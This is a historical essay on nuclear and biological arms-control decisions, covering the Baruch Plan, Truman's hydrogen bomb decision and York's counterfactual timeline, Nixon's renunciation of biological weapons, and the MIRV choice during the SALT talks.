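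Stimson wanted the United States itself to make the Soviets an offer, because he expected loose debate at an international conference to put them off. The Americans might lock away their existing bombs and share knowledge of peaceful uses in return for a ban on the bomb as a weapon. According to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic when it discussed the idea on September 21, Stimson's last day in office. But he had some support. The State Department's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, the published text of a memorandum to Truman after the meeting, backs an offer to stop making bombs if Russia and Britain did the same.

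Truman chose to work through the new United Nations instead, and two American groups prepared a plan. Dean Acheson of the State Department led one, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, led the other, a board of mostly scientific consultants. They published the plan in March 1946 as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants started from the fact that a country that wants atomic power has to mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, and most of these steps are also steps towards a bomb. If countries owned the plants and promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to watch everything all the time. The report therefore proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous activities, from mines to plants that made nuclear fuel, while countries kept the safe ones. The authority would also do research, so that its staff would know as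 much as anyone who might try to cheat and could offer help when they visited a country's laboratories.

Acheson's group saw the plan mainly as a way to warn other countries of a forbidden programme early enough for them to respond, and did not think it would make cheating impossible. The report left open how those countries should respond and when the United States would stop making bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a warning without penalties was too little. He added penalties for violations such as making a bomb, and insisted that no country be able to veto them in the UN Security Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. Baruch presented his version, the Baruch Plan, on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet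 delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. The table compares the two positions as they developed in the talks.

| Issue | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Each country keeps its own |
| Inspection | Wide access, including searches for hidden plants | Visits to declared plants at intervals |
| American bombs | Destroyed once controls work, with no date set | Destroyed within three months of a ban, before controls exist |
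| Punishment | No veto | Veto remains |

### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying and controlling the world's uranium, while the United States kept its bombs and perhaps went on making them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs first, and the two sides would then try to agree on how to detect cheating. Each government would have had to give up its protection in exchange for a promise, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

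Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the United States could be sure that others would not arm. Acheson had said in private that the United States would promise to hand everything over, but would not do so on the day it agreed to the plan. That same July, less than a month after the talks opened, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Baruch offered no date for scrapping anything, whereas Charles Evans Hughes had opened the naval conference of 1921 by naming the American warships he would scrap.

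Even if both sides had honored the plan, it would have left them unequal. After destroying its bombs, the United States would still have had people who knew how to make them, while the Soviet Union would have stopped its work before learning how. The Soviets would no longer have had to fear a sudden atomic attack, but they would have remained behind.

The dispute over inspection was about secrecy as well as cheating. Foreign inspectors travelling freely would have seen where Soviet industry was and how weak the country still was after the war. The American plan of attack depended on such knowledge, and Harmon's committee complained that reliable information about where Soviet stockpiles were was limited. Soviet leaders could see the danger without knowing of the plan. But the Americans were right that inspectors who visited only declared plants would not find a secret one.

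The veto caused the most heated argument. On December 31, 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet diplomats could see that without a veto they would lose most votes, including any vote to punish the Soviet Union. Removing the veto might have made little practical difference, since the only punishment likely to stop a major power from building a bomb was war, and the Security Council could not have prevented a war. The Soviet delegation later offered majority voting inside the control body "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans could have explored this offer, but Baruch insisted on his original terms.

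The talks continued for almost three years without narrowing the differences much. The UN suspended them in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

### Would Stalin have stopped?

The dates support the view that Stalin would not have stopped. He ordered the crash programme three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum and ten months before Baruch spoke. The project was an enormous burden on a country devastated by war, and the Soviet government originally aimed to test a bomb around the beginning of 1948.

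Soviet documents strengthen the case. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes secret cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any checks. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were making the same criticism, and proposed adding international control and inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed within two days. The concession looks like an attempt to win the public argument, since neither man suggested slowing the bomb programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

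The Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly holds that Stalin would not accept such a plan when he was close to having his own bomb, though in 1946 he was still three years away. The CIA concluded in 1950 that Soviet concern for security and sovereignty probably ruled out any control agreement the West would accept.

The other view is that American conduct ruined a real chance of agreement. Stimson had predicted this, and the terms of the offer partly support the argument. American Scientist holds that Baruch's changes made the plan easier for Molotov to reject as a "veiled monopoly" for the United States. Wu finds that American officials thought hard about whether the system would be safe but little about whether the Soviets could accept it. They also believed they had many years to spare, which encouraged them to insist on their own terms. A historian cited by Wu suggests that Stalin might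 have tolerated foreign inspectors if the Americans had recognised Eastern Europe as his sphere of influence, though Wu notes that nobody can prove or disprove this.

It isn't clear that the Americans still wanted the Soviets to accept. By January 1947 demobilisation had gone so far that, according to another writer whom Wu quotes, acceptance would have left the United States "naked". Gromyko's recollection supports a similar doubt, because he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His testimony therefore doesn't settle what Stalin would have done if he had believed the Americans would give up the bomb.

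On balance, the first view is more convincing about 1946. The plan's terms made it easier for Stalin to reject, but that does not mean he would have accepted better ones, and no document shows him willing to stop. But the Americans never tested him with Stimson's simpler offer. The main danger in that offer was that Stalin would agree and then continue in secret, and the United States would lose part of its lead. In 1945 that lead was long enough for the United States to take some of that risk.

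The United States may have had its best chance before it used the bomb. The Soviet effort was small until Hiroshima made it urgent, and Holloway writes that Stalin saw the bomb's use against Japan as a move against the Soviet Union. The Soviets would probably have built a bomb anyway, since the basic physics was public before the war, but they might have done so later and with less haste.

### Was the later race inevitable?

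If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever anyone offered him, p was close to 1, and the case meets Gentzel's condition of inevitability but fails the other condition. Only force could then have prevented the Soviet bomb, and the United States had neither the means to be sure of success nor the will to try. With p and q both close to 1, a bigger and earlier American build-up would have added to the harm of the race without preventing it, unless it made the later race less dangerous.

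If American secrecy and negotiating terms ruined a real chance to prevent the later race, then that race was not inevitable when the war ended, and became so partly because of how the United States used its lead. In that case, an early start may have made q higher than p by convincing Stalin that he could not be safe without a bomb of his own.

After Stalin's decree of August 1945, a Soviet bomb was very likely and some competition was hard to avoid, but neither country was obliged to build on the scale that followed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the American stockpile reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, more than 180 times as many as in the year of the first Soviet test.

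## Should the United States have waited before building the hydrogen bomb?

Five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman committed the United States to developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The case for it relied heavily on the claim that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Some of the government's scientific advisers had instead recommended something close to prepared waiting. The dates of the later American and Soviet tests show roughly how a late start would have turned out.

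### A bomb with no upper limit

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. Its power has a practical limit because these materials are very expensive and too much of them in one place starts to react by itself. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, mainly two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. Fusion needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so designers use a fission bomb to ignite the fuel.

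Deuterium does not explode without that trigger, and it was cheap. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts its cost at cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fission material. Designers who can ignite it can therefore keep adding more, limited only by the weight an aircraft or ship can carry.

However, the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. It rises roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys about a hundred times the area. Several ordinary atomic bombs could therefore cause much of the damage that one hydrogen bomb would.

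In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super. Edward Teller had been working on the idea since 1942, but the effort had shrunk to a few people doing calculations.

### The case for a crash programme

On October 5, 1949, Lewis Strauss wrote to his four colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urging an effort on the hydrogen bomb comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He said that this was "the way to stay ahead".

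Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, independently reached a similar view. On October 10 they told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They argued that the Soviets would struggle to match the United States in ordinary atomic bombs and so had every incentive to be first with the Super. They also noted that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements. Three days later Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, the American situation would be "hopeless".

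All this was inference from what the Soviets might sensibly do, much like Compton's 1942 warning about Germany. Kapitza had in fact left the Soviet atomic project in 1945 after quarrelling with its chief, Lavrentiy Beria. According to Galison and Bernstein, John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted to the laboratory that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet efforts, and said they should therefore stop assuming any timetable and work as fast as their resources allowed.

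### What the advisers recommended

The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for their opinion. Eight of the nine members met in late October under Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none would endorse a high-priority programme. They all hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and disagreed only about what the United States should promise.

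Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned it in even stronger terms but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

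The rest of the report is less famous, but it shows that the advisers did not propose to stand still. They recommended:

- studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium for fission bombs
- adapting atomic weapons for use on the battlefield
- building a source of neutrons that could, among other things, make tritium
- continuing work on the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion fuel, if tests planned for 1951 went well.

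Most of this would have shortened a later programme to build the Super. So in practice the committee recommended a form of prepared waiting, although the majority presented its recommendation as a permanent renunciation.

### How Truman decided

The commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. In a report that appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they normally decided such matters themselves but could not settle this one. Truman referred it to Dean Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman.

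In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed. The three men met only twice. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper sent to Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not keep others from developing it. By January 19 Truman had decided that the paper made good sense.

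On January 31, 1950, the three members of Truman's special committee on the hydrogen bomb recommended that he go ahead. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. He announced the decision that day as a continuation of existing work, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman asked what the Soviets could do, but Acheson had considered what they would do if the United States held back. His advisers agreed that the government had to assume a Soviet programme, and he could not understand why Oppenheimer and Conant thought the Soviets might follow an American example of restraint. Bundy, who later became Oppenheimer's friend, concluded that neither man ever gave a solid reason for this hope.

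The hope wasn't central to the committee's report, though. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer saying over lunch on October 29 that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans did not, but in their written statement the majority hoped only to limit war "by example". They answered the argument about the Soviets by saying that the Soviets might well not succeed within a decade. If the Soviets did succeed, the majority argued, an American programme would not have deterred them, and American atomic bombs would be about as effective as a Super for retaliation.

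So the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same possibility. If the Soviet Union was going to build the bomb regardless, p and q were both close to 1. The Joint Chiefs' case depended on how dangerous it would be for the United States to start late, and they did not say that starting first would prevent the later race.

### How late would the United States have been?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York worked this out from the dates of the actual tests. He developed the argument in a book, *The Advisors*. York knew the programme from the inside, having been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which Teller helped to found. The table lists the tests that matter most.

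| Date | Country | Test | Yield (megatons) | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | A true hydrogen bomb, but far too heavy to drop |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 | A very large fission bomb |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 0.4 | A bomb with limited fusion, small enough to drop |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | A true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
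| November 23, 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few | An air-dropped bomb |

Strauss thought Truman had acted just in time, since the first Soviet thermonuclear test, Joe 4, came less than a year after the first American one, Mike. But his comparison counts Joe 4 as a hydrogen bomb. According to the History News Network, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe analysed the debris in 1953 and concluded that it was not one, though it had produced a substantial fusion reaction. The Soviets could not scale up its design to many megatons. They tested their first true hydrogen bomb three years after Mike and about twenty months after the American Bravo test.

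York then imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had not followed its example. The Soviets would still have tested Joe 4 in August 1953. By then the United States would have had King, so Joe 4 would have roughly matched but not surpassed the largest American bomb. Debris from Joe 4 would also have shown that the Soviets were using fusion, and Washington would have started a crash programme.

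The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. If it had started after Joe 4 and taken as long, it would have tested in the spring of 1956 (York gives April). York thought the work might well have gone faster because of wider support, better computers and data from the booster tests, so he put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, leaving the United States between two months ahead and five months behind. York did not think a few months mattered, because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes years and the United States had greater capacity to produce them.

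This comparison slightly favors the late starter, because the Soviet bomb of 1955 was a usable weapon, whereas Mike weighed about 80 tons and was only an experiment. The United States took 49 months from Truman's decision to Bravo. If it had started after Joe 4 and taken just as long, it would have tested a usable bomb in September 1957, 22 months after the Soviets. It might have avoided much of this delay by starting with lithium deuteride, the more practical fuel that both Joe 4 and Bravo used, so 22 months is a pessimistic estimate.

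York's result also depends on Joe 4 having served as a warning. If the Soviets had gone straight to the bomb they tested in November 1955, and the Americans had begun only then, the same intervals would have put the first American test in August 1958 and a usable American bomb at the end of 1959, four years after the Soviet one. The committee's plan would have reduced the danger of such a surprise by continuing research at home, but could not have removed it.

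The timing is also uncertain because the crucial step was an invention. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a way for a small fission explosion to ignite any amount of fusion fuel until 1951, after the crash programme had begun. In 1952, Bethe wrote that he thought no other scientist in the United States could have made Teller's discovery. If he was right, York's dates are less certain than they look, because nobody can predict when an invention will come. The Soviet Union's timing was uncertain for the same reason, since it had to find the idea too.

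York thought the Soviets would more likely have reached a true hydrogen bomb only in 1957 or 1958, after a successful American test. In reality, Mike had shown them that a much better design existed. Its fallout may also have given them a clue to that design. Research republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) found that debris could reveal that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, and that Britain had learned the key to the design from Soviet debris in 1955. Soviet weapons scientists have denied getting anything useful from Mike. Even without the debris, though, they knew that a bomb of that size was possible. If the United States had waited, they would have had to find that out for themselves.

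### What would have protected the country in the meantime

The United States would not have been defenceless during a delay. According to the Department of Energy, the US stockpile held about 1,170 bombs in 1953 and 2,400 in 1955. These totals reflect what actually happened, when the country also built the Super, but most of the weapons were fission bombs, and the committee wanted to make more fission bombs. The 1953 total was more than ten times what the CIA had expected the Soviets to have by then.

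King shows how powerful a bomb could be using fission alone. Bethe first proposed such a bomb as a substitute for the Super, but it became a backup. By the two-thirds rule, Mike would have destroyed about seven times the area that King could, and a three-megaton Soviet bomb about three times. The United States could have made up such differences by using more bombs, and few Soviet targets were large enough to need a Super. In 1952 a witness told a government panel that a single fission bomb could already destroy all but a few of the largest American cities. Soviet leaders could hardly have believed that a superbomb would let them attack without being ruined in return.

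One advantage of a hydrogen bomb was that it could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target, which mattered when bombers were inaccurate. But it would not have made the bombers safer from a surprise attack, because they would have stood on the same airfields whatever they carried. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the advisers in October 1949 that the weapon's chief value was psychological.

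Bundy found York's case persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who refused to build the bomb and then watched the Soviets apparently succeed would have suffered the heaviest political damage. The Sputnik panic suggests that he was right about the reaction. York's timeline also does not account for the possibility that a frightened Congress might have demanded a larger build-up than the one Truman began. But Teller and Strauss warned of a different risk, that the country would be at the mercy of the Soviet Union. On York's dates it would not have been, at least while the fission arsenal and the preparations continued.

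### Was Stalin going to build it anyway?

York's argument that waiting was safe does not depend on Soviet restraint. There is little sign that Stalin would have held back, and Bundy found no evidence of hesitation in Moscow. Soviet scientists had been studying fusion weapons for years, and both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. The Soviets had also learned about the American work from Klaus Fuchs, who attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946 while spying for them.

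Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and later became the country's most famous dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

Sakharov worked on the Soviet project, and as a dissident he had no reason to defend Stalin or Beria. But he was a young physicist at the time and had no part in Stalin's decisions. His account is convincing about a one-sided American promise not to build the bomb, which the committee's majority wanted. It's less clear whether his account applies to an agreement that the United States could check and would abandon if the Soviets broke it. It also doesn't show how soon the Soviets would have succeeded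 without the Mike test to motivate them.

### The proposal to postpone the test

In 1952 a State Department panel on disarmament made one more attempt to stop the weapon before it existed. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, whose members included Vannevar Bush, the leading organiser of American wartime science, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy was its secretary.

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that in May Bush suggested, only as an illustration, telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they did not. The United States could check compliance without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that this would undercut the American position that inspection had to come first in any disarmament agreement.

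The panel then heard from outside experts, who are unnamed in the minutes enclosed with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952). A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay new American weapons, because the Soviets would clearly keep working towards such weapons anyway. A scientist disagreed, saying that American success would greatly encourage the Soviets and that they might not go ahead without it. He thought the hydrogen bomb, unlike the atomic bomb, might be mainly a weapon of horror rather than one that could decide a war.

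Bush and Oppenheimer urged Acheson to postpone the first test. Bush thought the last chance to block the weapon would disappear once somebody showed that it worked. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and Bundy thought Acheson was almost certainly right that the weapon's technical success and political support had made it unstoppable. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. When others suggested waiting until after the presidential election on November 4, he rejected even that because he thought it would let politics affect national security. The test, called Mike, took place on November 1. Two years later, at the hearings that ended Oppenheimer's government career, his accusers cited his advice to delay it.

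### A missed chance, or none at all?

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two courses put before him but should have been offered a third. Building on Fermi and Rabi's idea, he sketched an agreement that neither country would set off a fusion explosion large enough to leave traces in the atmosphere outside its borders. Both could continue theoretical work. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and aircraft had already detected the first Soviet atomic test from its debris. Such a ban would therefore not have required the foreign inspectors whom Stalin had refused to accept under the Baruch Plan.

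Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and the officials who prepared papers for Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal never studied it. Bundy blamed secrecy, distrust of Moscow and the bitterness between the two scientific camps. He thought disgust with Teller's and Strauss's lobbying might have driven Oppenheimer into blanket opposition. On October 21, 1949, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but within ten days he opposed any development of it.

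Barton Bernstein, Galison's co-author, was more doubtful in another 1989 article, *Crossing the Rubicon*, that there had been a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. There are good reasons for doubt. Truman and Acheson did not trust the Soviets, and by 1952 American troops were fighting Soviet allies in Korea. The ban would also have been hard to define. Booster tests involve fusion too, so the United States would have had to either give up a weapon its advisers strongly favoured or agree on a line between boosters and the Super. Joe 4 would have fallen close to any such line.

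The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued, in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), that the Soviets could use a pause to catch up and then break it. This argument was serious after the Bravo test, when the United States had a lead to lose, but weaker before the Mike test, when neither country had a working hydrogen bomb.

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. He complained mainly that nobody tried. York thought there was much less than an even chance of delaying the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were both in power. Even if the chance was only 5%, holding back would have been worthwhile if the benefit of avoiding the hydrogen bomb race was more than nineteen times the harm of starting late. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, but they don't need to settle it to judge whether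 Truman should have made an offer. The United States could have proposed a ban in 1950 while its scientists went on calculating, and it would have lost almost no time if the Soviets had refused.

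## What happened when states held back, and when they did not?

Truman never offered to hold back on the hydrogen bomb, so he never found out whether the Soviet Union would have done the same. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. Around June 1970, Nixon's administration began deploying missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, a type the Soviet Union had not yet tested.

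### The weapon Nixon gave up

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In public he stressed that the effects of such weapons could be massive and impossible to control.

Officials also had more practical reasons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might copy them once American scientists had shown how to make them work. The government also wanted to quieten critics of its use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test range in Utah after a trial of nerve gas.

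Nixon applied restraint selectively. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian), the order that put his decision into effect, told officials to stop treating chemical and biological warfare as one category. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

Nixon (1969) also backed a British draft of a treaty against biological warfare, and said the United States would try to clarify it to include the necessary safeguards. The final treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, had few safeguards. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

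### In what sense did restraint fail?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. From about 1973 it built a network of institutes, disguised as civilian laboratories, that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield calls this the largest biological weapons programme in history and attributes it partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. In fact, the United States had destroyed its weapons and closed its programme.

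In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

If Nixon meant to get the Soviet Union to stop, he failed completely, but it's much less clear that he left the United States worse off. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and the United States could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. Keeping the American programme would probably not have stopped the Soviet one either, since the Soviets had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. In the earlier model's terms, p and q were both close to 1, so racing would have added the harm of a second programme without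 preventing the Soviet one.

The Soviet Union also gained little from its advantage, because it couldn't threaten anyone with the weapons without admitting that it had broken the treaty. The programme was still extremely dangerous, because there could be accidents, a Soviet leader might have used the weapons in a war, and its scientists might later have sold what they knew. But an American arsenal would not have removed those dangers.

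The United States was worse off for not understanding the Soviet work in the 1970s, because it could otherwise have spent more on vaccines, drugs and ways to detect an attack. Prepared waiting is weakest when a rival can hide its programme, because the side that waits doesn't know what to prepare for.

Without inspections, the Americans also could not show that they had stopped, so Soviet officials who wanted money for their own laboratories could keep claiming that the American programme had continued in secret. Inspectors might have weakened that claim, although a government as suspicious as the Soviet one could have found reasons to dismiss their findings.

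However, a treaty with inspections was probably not possible in 1972. The Soviet Union had consistently refused to let foreigners search its territory, and a plant that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to make biological weapons. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories. So the choice in 1972 was most likely between a treaty without inspectors and no treaty. Since the United States had already decided it did not want the weapons, it lost little by signing, as long as it didn't treat the Soviet signature as proof of compliance.

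### How one missile came to threaten several

The second decision concerned multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A rocket lifts the warheads above the atmosphere on a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, which has its own engine and guidance. The bus releases one warhead towards the first target, then changes course and releases the next towards another, which may be far from the first. The older MRV scattered several warheads around a single target. According to Time, the United States planned to have 500 Minuteman III missiles, a new land-based type that could carry up to three warheads each.

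MIRVs give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, any warhead has a 62% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, and one country attacks the other's silos.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 380 | 144 |
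| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up all its missiles and the victim still has 380. Even if every warhead destroyed its target, both sides would end up with none. With three warheads per missile, the attacker ends up with more than twice as many missiles as the victim. Each country therefore has a reason to fire early in a crisis, if only because the other does too.

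The 62% figure comes from *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decision, and applies to a 50-kiloton warhead that usually lands within about an eighth of a mile of a hardened silo. The first MIRVs were less effective against silos. In 1967 the defence official Paul Nitze told Congress that ten such warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields as one ten-megaton bomb, but at most 1.7 times as many hardened silos. The example also leaves out submarines, which would have survived to retaliate. But accuracy was improving, and planners on both sides could see that it would keep improving.

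### An answer to defences that a treaty then limited

American officials often justified MIRVs as an answer to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and the Americans feared that it would build more to protect other cities. The United States would then need more warheads to exhaust the interceptors.

Planners first thought of MIRVs as a way to cover more targets, not to overcome Moscow's missile defences. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling the Senate that planners in 1961–62 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and thought of dividing each missile's payload to cover them. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, said that work on MIRVs was funded before Washington knew of the Moscow system.

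McNamara, who had approved MIRVs as defence secretary in 1964, found the argument about Soviet defences useful against his own generals, who wanted an American ABM system and many more missiles. He could tell them that an attacker with MIRVs would overwhelm any defence, and that American MIRVs would let the existing missiles cover the extra targets.

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 then limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It mainly limited radars and launchers, which, like the warships covered by the Washington Naval Treaty, were large, expensive and easy for rivals to watch. An American planner who assumed in 1969 that the Soviet Union would build nationwide defences would have been wrong.

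The treaty removed the main public reason for MIRVs but did not stop them. In March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviets had no ABM deployment. "We do not," Schlesinger replied. He added that the United States would not deploy them in that case, although it had already been deploying them for almost four years. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, reproduces the testimony in an essay for the Stimson Center.

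MIRVs probably helped to bring about the ABM Treaty by showing both countries that defences were hopeless. To that extent, they were an early start that prevented a different race. But the treaty didn't need MIRVs on the scale that followed. Albert Wohlstetter told the Senate in 1969 that simple MRVs were the counter to missile defences, and that MIRVs were meant for dispersed, vulnerable targets. The physicist Richard Garwin thought MIRVs were a surer way through defences than decoys, which a good radar might pick out. Even if he was right, the United States could have tested MIRVs and kept them in reserve unless the Soviets built up their defences.

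### The ban that neither side wanted

On April 9, 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both suspend deployment of new offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution was not binding and did not ask the United States to give up MIRVs unilaterally. Two Republicans, John Cooper and Edward Brooke, sponsored it. The Democratic leadership also supported it, arguing that new weapons could upset a balance that both countries then considered sufficient (Congressional Record, 1970). The first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs entered service that June.

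The two governments were already in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and each proposed a ban that the other was bound to refuse. According to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, the American version would have stopped deployment but let the United States, which had finished testing, go on making and storing MIRVs. The Soviet version banned production and deployment, which nobody could check, but allowed the Soviet Union to test. The Americans also demanded inspections on Soviet soil. Krepon adds in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the Americans wanted limits on Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

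A ban on flight-testing MIRVs (missiles with several separately aimed warheads) was workable because no military would rely on a MIRV it had never flown, and each country could watch the other's missile tests from outside. Krepon reports in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that an official advisory committee under John McCloy told the administration it could monitor such a ban without inspectors. Opponents replied that the Soviets might already have tested enough. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, had flown with three warheads, though these later turned out not to be separately aimed. Foster argued that the Soviets might deploy a MIRV version after further tests on the ground.

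The United States accepted a ban on biological weapons that it could not verify, and avoided a ban on MIRVs that it probably could have verified. The military value of the weapons explains this better than the difficulty of verification. Officials thought biological weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal. MIRVs multiplied that arsenal cheaply, at a time when Congress did not want to pay for more missiles and the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year. Krepon thinks the main motives for MIRVs were this Soviet build-up and the wish to target Soviet weapons.

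The build-up was a serious reason to respond in some way. But Senator Henry Jackson pointed out in 1972 that the Soviets had 50% more launchers and far larger missiles, so they could eventually gain a lead in MIRVs that the Americans could not reduce. Jackson opposed Senate attempts to restrict MIRVs, yet his figures are at least as good an argument for a mutual ban, because they imply that the United States was starting a race in which the Soviets had the better long-term position.

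Moscow might not have agreed to ban MIRV tests, since by 1970 a ban would have left the Americans with a proven design and the Soviets without one. William Hyland, who worked for Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the first SALT agreements, but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have persuaded both the Pentagon and the Soviets to accept a ban. The better time for one was before the first American test in August 1968, when both countries would have given up an equal chance to develop MIRVs.

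### What the lead was worth

The table shows what followed. The warhead totals are approximate. They include bombs on long-range aircraft but exclude shorter-range weapons, of which the American stockpile had thousands at its peak in 1967.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRV test | 1968 | 1973 |
| First deployed on land | 1970 | 1975 |
| First deployed on submarines | 1971 | 1978 |
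| Strategic warheads, 1970 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
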